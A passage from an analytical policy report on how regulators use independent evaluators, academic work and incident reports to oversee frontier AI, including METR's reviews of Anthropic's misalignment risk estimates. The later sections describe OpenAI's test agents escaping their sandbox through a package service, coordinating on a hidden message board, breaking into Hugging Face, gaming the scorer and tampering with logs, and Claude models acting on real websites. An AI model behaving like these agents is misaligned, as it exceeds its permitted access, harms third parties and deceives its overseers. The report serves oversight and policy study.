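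A post on the tender by SamuelK, who advises bidders on EU contracts, supports both explanations. SamuelK complained that such contracts usually went to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork but little about AI, and urged AI safety organisations to apply instead, offering free help. The post also listed gaining "the network and influence to shape AI in Europe" as a benefit. The Commission probably got better contractors because such people applied, but they may also want to influence its policy.

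The small number of experts in the field seems to explain most of the Commission's choices, at least for biological risks and probably for loss of control, but it doesn't justify letting the same people check their own work. The regulation partly addresses this problem. If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model, it must consider whether that would affect the member's current task on the panel and, if so, give that task to someone else. The regulation has no equivalent rule for a member whose employer has a contract with the AI Office, although the declarations should reveal the contract and the secretariat could then act.

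It would help if members with ties to a contractor explained a test to the panel but left others, such as the many academics with no stake in it, to judge its quality. The Commission could also have a second group repeat part of the work. In the invented example, that group might put the unaided chance of production at 2% or 15%, and officials would learn how uncertain their threshold was.

Evaluators who also work for developers have the opposite conflict of interest, because they depend on those companies for access and income. A panel of only such evaluators might be too lenient, while a panel of only the AI Office's contractors might ask for too much testing. A mix is better than either alone, provided that everyone can see which members work for whom.

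### What the Commission's own tests change

With its own thresholds and tests, the AI Office would no longer have to judge every company by tests the industry designed. If a developer reported that its model was well below the dangerous tier, but the Commission's private test put it above the threshold, the developer would have to explain the difference. The developer's elicitation may have been weak, its tier may be in the wrong place, or the Commission's test may be wrong.

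But a private test, like a developer's secret method, can't easily become the state of the art, because other developers can't adopt it and outsiders can hardly check it. The test can show that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, but the AI Office would need more evidence to prove that the developer should have used a better method.

The contracts also require a reference procedure for assessing risk and a template for reporting the results, which are more likely to influence what developers do. Neither contains secret questions, so the Commission could publish both. If the template had one line for the number of attempts per task and another for any extra training, a developer that left them blank would draw attention to what it had not done.

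The risk models are harder to publish because a detailed account of how an attack might succeed could help an attacker. But without that account, a developer can't tell whether a threshold is based on good evidence or on one workshop's guess, and a court might ask the same question if the AI Office used the threshold to restrict a model. The Commission could let the developer's specialists read the relevant parts under strict confidentiality while keeping the test questions to itself.

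The tests also reflect the contractors' and the Commission's judgement about which risks deserve attention. The Commission chose the five risk areas in 2025, and at least one of the contracts runs until the end of 2028. The panel discussed automated AI research in October 2026, but the topic has no lot of its own. The contractors on loss of control may cover it, and the AI Office can order some extra evaluations. A risk that fits none of the five areas would have to wait for a new tender, and the last one took about eight months from publication to the first project meeting.

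## Independent evaluators and academics: METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, spent eleven weeks of 2026 at Anthropic studying AI systems that speed up AI research. None of the Commission's six testing contracts is specifically about this subject. METR also reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic permitted the work and had a say in what METR could publish.

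### What Anthropic argued

Anthropic's second Risk Report came out in August 2026. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, most of which rest on one of three things:

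- Capability: the models probably can't do much serious harm covertly.
- Alignment: it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned across the board without Anthropic having noticed. The company bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a look at how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour.
- Safeguards: if a model did try something, monitoring, isolated test environments and reviews of code changes might stop it. For a model that is misaligned across the board, Anthropic claims only that this is "somewhat likely".

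Each of these can compensate for the others. A model too weak to hide an attempt at sabotage is fairly safe even if its aims are bad, and a very capable model is safe if its aims are good.

### Why METR agreed

METR's review of this part appeared on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk in July was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

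The reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and a company and its reviewer estimate the chance of each:

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model has harmful aims that nobody has noticed | 2% | 30% |
| It is able to cause a catastrophe covertly | 1% | 1% |
| The safeguards fail to stop it | 30% | 80% |
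| All three | 0.006% | 0.24% |
| All three, if the next model's capability figure is 50% | 0.3% | 12% |

The company and the reviewer would both call the current model's risk low, and a regulator who read only their conclusions would think they agreed. For the next model, the reviewer's risk estimate is forty times the company's, and one of them would probably want to stop.

So METR's agreement applies to the models of July 2026 and is only weak evidence about their successors. It also depends on the models lacking an ability, which tests can't prove. The tests are also becoming less informative. According to the commentary on the Risk Report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that such capabilities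 are getting harder to measure as well.

### What the public version left out

METR read the internal version of the Risk Report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with only the public report would therefore have had too favourable a view of this safeguard.

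Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments, and none to its conclusions. The examples stayed private, so readers have METR's opinion of the monitoring but not the evidence behind it.

The difference between the two versions is clearer in the part about automated research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording is literally true of 1.97, but most readers would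 assume a smaller number.

In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had not announced a crossing, so anyone who planned to act on such an announcement would still have been waiting.

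METR had found something similar in the spring, when it reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous report. METR (2026) objected that a survey of how staff used the model was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would be useful for regulators to consider other evidence in the same way, since a conclusion can be true even when the argument given for it is weak.

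Preparing for an outside review can also reveal incidents that a company has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases in which its models had reached real systems, and disclosed three. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

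METR's reviews may be most useful to the AI Office as a guide to what to ask for. The Office can't learn the withheld examples from the reviews, but it knows that the examples exist and concern monitoring. It could request them from Anthropic under Article 91, along with the private estimate of the research speed-up.

### Access, time and the right to publish

METR called its October review "relatively lightweight". It worked only from the internal report, so it could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning but had little chance of finding facts that Anthropic had left out of both versions of the report.

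Anthropic has given METR more access at other times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. In March 2026, it showed METR five passages missing from the public version of another report and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

The study of automated research was much more extensive. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. That is roughly half a year of one person's work on one question at one company. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people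 to cover all developers and all risks, so it could not do this often.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On a combined index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Because the test scores alone were inconclusive, METR had to rely heavily on the internal evidence.

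METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't see it. Their terms let them say that evidence had been redacted and whether a finding depended on redacted evidence. They also published a table of what they could and could not discuss.

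Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued against relying on evaluators' judgement in this way. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so talk of "verifying" a company's claims about it makes little sense. Cotra argues that evaluators should instead produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then try the same safeguards, scientists without a stake in the industry could contribute, and readers could tell a good evaluator from one that is friendly to the company.

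Anthropic made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason not to publish it, but it doesn't apply to sharing it with a regulator bound by confidentiality. The AI Office doesn't build models, so Anthropic could show it the unredacted study without speeding up any developer.

Anthropic also controlled the scope of the review. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public doesn't know what the check would have found.

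On 15 October, while the study was still under way, Anthropic announced broader terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), promising METR "employee-like access". A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), says that six people get nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team and that the company cannot veto their risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

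Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An auditor with such ties to a client would often have to step aside.

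Gyges is right about authority, but the point about closeness is weaker, because METR has repeatedly published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Its criticism in May did not prevent the much deeper access that began in August. However, this is a short record with one company, and METR has acknowledged that it could lose access in future by criticising redactions.

### Who pays the evaluators

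METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn study. According to its every.org donation page, it cannot accept money from employees of frontier AI companies, or money given at their direction. The rule seems to have been looser once. In a forum post, elizabethbarnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

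METR does accept free use of models. In the autumn study, it used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. Running the newest models for weeks is expensive, so free access is valuable, but METR can hardly use it for anything except more work of the same kind.

The research group Epoch AI, by contrast, takes paid work from developers and lists that work on its website. Its clients have included xAI, for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic, for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. The British government and METR have also paid it. An evaluator with many clients depends less on any one of them, and readers who see the list can take xAI's payment into account when they judge a result about xAI. But a developer can still decline to hire Epoch again after a bad result, just as it can decline to readmit METR.

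The donation rule therefore removes only one source of pressure, and job prospects are another. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed this, whereas most readers would not have learned that an official was considering a move to industry.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who needs the company's models, office and permission falls somewhat short of the second standard. A regulator could reduce that dependence by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on developers, but it would still need enough knowledge to choose them well.

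### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Journal later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

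OpenAI said an investigation found that the people it dismissed had broken clear policies and mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not disclose what the information was or who received it.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems' behaviour could still be monitored. The researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. ABC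 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share a document through the wrong channel. Neither side has published the documents that would show whether that happened, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone in another department for it.

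Either way, an engineer at a developer now has reason to be careful about what she tells an evaluator. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Staff might then answer an on-site evaluator's questions correctly but give no hints about what else to ask. Whistleblower laws may not help much, because they mostly protect people who report to an authority or to their own managers, and METR is neither. A contract between developer and evaluator could fix this by listing what staff may discuss and who decides in doubtful cases.

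### The International AI Safety Report

Academics usually work with less direct evidence. The International AI Safety Report, their most prominent joint work, summarises published research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to manage those risks, without testing any models itself.

Governments backed the idea at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, later one of the Code's chairs, to lead it. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and AISI provided the secretariat. Reviewers from companies and civil society comment on drafts, as does an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, but the writers have the final say. That makes the report more independent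 than the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which governments approve line by line. However, no government has formally committed itself to the report's findings.

The report's most important finding for someone who has to judge safeguards is that there is only limited evidence of how well companies' risk management works in practice, even though companies increasingly document it. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's pre-release test results do not reliably predict what it will do in the world.

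A developer can't use this literature to prove that its safeguards are adequate, and a regulator can't easily use it to prove that they are inadequate. Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the Code, the developer has it, because it must justify why the risk is acceptable.

The evidence is thin partly because the people who would normally collect it lack access to the systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that companies' terms of service, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith safety research. Some researchers feared that companies would suspend their accounts or sue them. Several companies ran access programmes for researchers, but these were poorly funded and not independent of the companies' interests. The paper proposed a "safe harbour", in which companies promise not to punish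 researchers who follow agreed rules.

Cost would still be a problem for academics who had permission to test models. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated company network. A university group that wanted to give five models ten attempts each would need five billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that experiment would cost $25,000, and rerunning it to correct a mistake would cost more. The group could not have bought access to Claude Mythos Preview at any price.

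### When regulators have used this work

Officials can read all of these publications, but that doesn't mean they have relied on them. There are a few cases with better evidence.

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, is the clearest example of lawmakers citing outside experts. In 2025 a working group led by academics and policy researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 contains all three, and its opening findings refer to the group's principles.

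On 30 September 2026, METR's president testified in person to a US Senate subcommittee, at senators' request, about incidents with AI agents. The text is available as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. Senators do not enforce rules on AI models, and it is too early to say whether the testimony will affect a law.

Other government bodies have adopted outside evaluators' methods. CAISI used Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench to assess Kimi K3, and SecureBio, a contractor for the AI Office, is bringing its existing virology test into the Commission's programme. These are probably the strongest cases of officials relying on outside expertise, since their own results depend on the quality of someone else's test.

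The evidence for other connections is weaker. METR says it provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, works with AISI and belongs to a Californian cybersecurity task force, but it doesn't describe what any of them did with its help. The AI Office does not appear to have cited METR's reviews of Anthropic in a public decision. The Code bars signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators who test within certain limits, which is close to a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues had proposed something similar a year earlier, but the similarity doesn't show that the drafters took the idea from them.

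### Good methods, older models

An academic test can be ahead of company practice. Universities have less reason than developers to avoid tests that make models look dangerous, and they gain recognition when others use their tests. They also tend to publish the details. A test published with its code and data easily meets one of the criteria that Eder and colleagues proposed for the state of the art, availability, and has a good chance of meeting another, verifiability.

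METR's work meets these criteria unevenly. Its best-known public result is that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. Anyone with the tasks and a model can try to repeat that measurement, but outsiders can't repeat the study at Anthropic. Even for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Cotra considers fairly transparent, METR publicly described its methods but did not release its prompts or code. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, responded to the new access at Anthropic by saying that expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

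Deep access and repeatable methods therefore tend to come from different people. An embedded evaluator can tell the AI Office that a particular company's monitoring is weak, but can't easily establish that every company should now adopt a better method, because the evaluator may be unable to describe that method in public.

Academic findings quickly go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out two months before AISI's first results on Mythos Preview. Mougan and colleagues' paper on proportionate testing appeared the year after the workshop it came from, and developers released several generations of models in between.

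A research method stays useful longer than the results it produces. If a university group shows that a certain kind of further training doubles an older open-weight model's score on a cyber test, the score soon matters little, but the AI Office can ask a developer to apply the same training to its newest model. The developer would have to do so or explain why its own method is at least as good. It would help to have an evaluator such as METR observe how hard the company tried.

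## Reports that companies must file, and the break-in at Hugging Face

METR could study Anthropic only because the company allowed it. But developers must send regulators certain reports about new models and serious incidents. The best-known incident so far happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's law apparently did not require OpenAI to report it. Neither OpenAI nor the European Commission seems to have said whether the company filed a report in Europe.

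### Reports on new models

A company that has signed the Code gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets the company redact passages only where national security law requires it. The report must describe how the company ran and scored its evaluations, how it elicited the model's abilities, what would make its safety case fail, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

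It also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check the test itself as well as the company's description. Suppose a software fault ended one in ten attempts early and made the model look weaker than it is. There would be a 59% chance that five samples included none of the affected attempts, but less than a 1% chance with fifty. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should whenever a low score is the main argument for releasing a model.

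If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one, by which time the public may have been using the model for three weeks.

Most of the Hugging Face attack came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a Model Report would have revealed little about that model. At most, the AI Office might have read a general outline of it in OpenAI's plans. The California Legislature's *SB 53* goes further by requiring the largest developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned its cyber tests.

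### Reports on incidents

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Code sets the deadlines. A company has two days to report if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods begin as soon as the company reasonably suspects such an incident. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

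| | EU (Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, and enforceable since 2 August | Yes, since 1 January | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New York State |
| Deadline for the first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
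| When the clock starts | The company learns of, or suspects, its model's involvement | The company discovers the incident | The company determines that an incident occurred |

Governor Kathy Hochul announced New York's deadline when she signed the law in December 2025. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

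California asks for much less detail than the EU. The statute, as published by CounselStack, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU's Code also requires the chain of events, the harm and its victims, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause.

The public sees almost none of this. The Code does not require companies to publish incident reports. California exempts the reports from public records requests, though the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). SB 53 also requires an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information from 2027, but a rival developer is unlikely to learn from it which safeguard had failed.

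### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that fetched software packages. They broke through that service, found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, and used them and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get in. They copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

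Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date, agents in training have reached the internet through the package service | An OpenAI team sees some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
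| 5 July | OpenAI takes the package service offline after an outage | Responders find that someone had gained administrator control of it; tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the attack but doesn't know whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
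| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | The public learns whose agents they were |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public gets a fuller chronology |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI system. The company had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so the authorities first heard of the attack as a crime by an unknown culprit. An OpenAI spokesperson later said that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but no public record seems to show which authorities or when.

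An official who had read only OpenAI's first statement on the break-in would have overestimated the company's monitoring. In that statement, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described how a model had found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers and said that "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." According to the August report, the alert that started the investigation came six days after the break-in had ended and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face only by following up on that alert.

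OpenAI published the correction itself, along with the warnings it had missed, and acknowledged that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response. Without that report, outsiders might never have learned that responders had traced an alert to the right evaluation two weeks before the break-in and decided to let it keep running.

### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI also let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate at the company for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on a message board they had made. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

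Their most useful finding concerned the agents' aim. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after test solutions. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarised evidence that they had a cheat for the whole of ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the automated scorer into accepting their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. If the agents had only wanted the answers, a developer could largely solve the problem by keeping answers off the internet, but that would have done little to stop them from trying to trick the scorer or tamper with logs.

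OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July and to a fixed list of questions. That excluded the missed warnings in May and June and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. For those events, regulators have only OpenAI's account and whatever documents they can obtain. The investigators also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

They also had far too many transcripts to read in six days, so they used AI to analyse them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had played a small part in the attack. Once, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing at list prices, which OpenAI paid for. A regulator repeating the analysis would need a budget for the computing, and preferably a model from another company.

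According to The Decoder, METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. A regulator could make this a legal duty and choose the period and the questions itself.

### Did the law require a report?

California law apparently did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require serious harm, such as an injury caused by a loss of control. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

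That exclusion may be narrow. It applies to the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It covers evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so California could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have had to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI, not just an automated scorer, and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

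OpenAI would have had to make this judgement first, and it had good reason to read the definition narrowly. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that by September he was calling the gap a mistake. After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

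The EU's Code fits the event better because it explicitly counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI had signed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. The company linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

OpenAI could have objected that the Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity, and that the Act may not cover testing before release. The AI Office could not have used a fine to settle the argument, because its powers began only on 2 August. The Office later asked for more information, which suggests that whatever OpenAI had sent by then, under the Code or otherwise, was not enough to explain what had happened.

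### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on its definition of an incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored warnings, and misled the public about its safeguards.

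In its August report, OpenAI instead blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The missed warnings make this hard to accept fully. By early July the company knew that agents had taken over the package service once, and it restarted the tests within two days. It had blocked the routes it knew about, however, and the agents then escaped through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI could have foreseen that the agents would look for a new flaw, though not which one they would find.

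According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, since "loss of control" can mean many things. The state had to open an investigation to learn the total. It served a subpoena on 30 September, and says OpenAI responded with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

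OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Even a thousand violations would cost them only $5 million in total, which is very little for OpenAI. The state is also asking for orders to change how the company works and for the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and these demands matter more.

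### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's disclosures began on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. By 9 September it had described, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide anything.

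On 9 October Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026) reports that the police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had the message all that time, but only Anthropic could connect it to one of its models.

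The tip probably didn't violate any reporting deadline. Nobody was injured, and California's deadline is counted only from when a company discovers an incident. The Code and New York's law work in much the same way. This is reasonable, since nobody can report what they don't know about, but it gives companies an incentive not to look for incidents.

Suppose two companies each have 12 incidents in their test transcripts. One searches every transcript and reports all 12. The other searches a random 5% and has a 54% chance of finding none. The second company would look safer in its reports because it searched less. Regulators should ask how many transcripts a company searched, and how. Even a large search can miss an incident, as Anthropic's did in July.

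A lack of reports is equally hard to interpret. In July, KQED warned that other developers might have had similar incidents without disclosing them. By early October, Google had also disclosed one.

### What employees could add

Employees can tell a regulator about an incident that their company has missed, played down or decided not to report. The AI Office now has a channel for these reports. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against people who take evidence of systemic risk to the authorities, and reminding staff of the company's whistleblower policy every year. The Code does not make each example a separate duty.

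California law protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. SB 53's own protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a package server and notices agents leaving messages on it might not qualify, although she could be the first to see the problem.

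A channel also helps only if someone recognises the danger. At OpenAI, one team saw some of the agents' activity in May and responders saw more in June, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the message board meant. The staff who had seen it may not have thought there was anything to report, or some may have been worried and kept quiet. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn will not have encouraged anyone to speak up.

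California must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, and under the Code, developers should make it easier for users and other companies to do so. Hugging Face would have been an excellent source in July if it had known whose agents had attacked it.

### How an incident changes the state of the art

Since July, it has been much harder for a developer to argue that an isolated test environment with a single internal package service is good enough. The Code lists serious incidents and near misses involving "a similar model" among the reasons to update a Model Report, so the AI Office can raise this with every signatory. If Google has a model about as capable as OpenAI's, it may have to explain why the same thing could not happen in its own tests.

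After the incident, OpenAI took the automatic review system from its commercial products, which it had left off during the tests, and ran it on some of the agents' transcripts. It found that the system would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. OpenAI did this check itself, and an attack is easier to catch when one already knows it is there. Still, a company now needs a good reason to monitor its own experimental agents less closely than its customers' agents.

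OpenAI promised tighter controls in August, but in September a research model again gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Developers have since changed their practice. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

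The AI Office could reasonably ask other developers to match these measures or justify different ones. Requiring "no live internet access" would not have been enough in July. ExploitGym's agents officially had none, but they got out through the package service, which OpenAI has since removed from that research environment. Officials would need to ask about every system a test environment can reach, including those that seem harmless.

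Cutting off the internet also prevents testers from seeing how an agent behaves on real websites. They need realistic copies instead, and a capable model may notice that they are copies. A developer might therefore have good reason to allow some access in a particular test, provided that someone watches the agents closely and can stop them at once.
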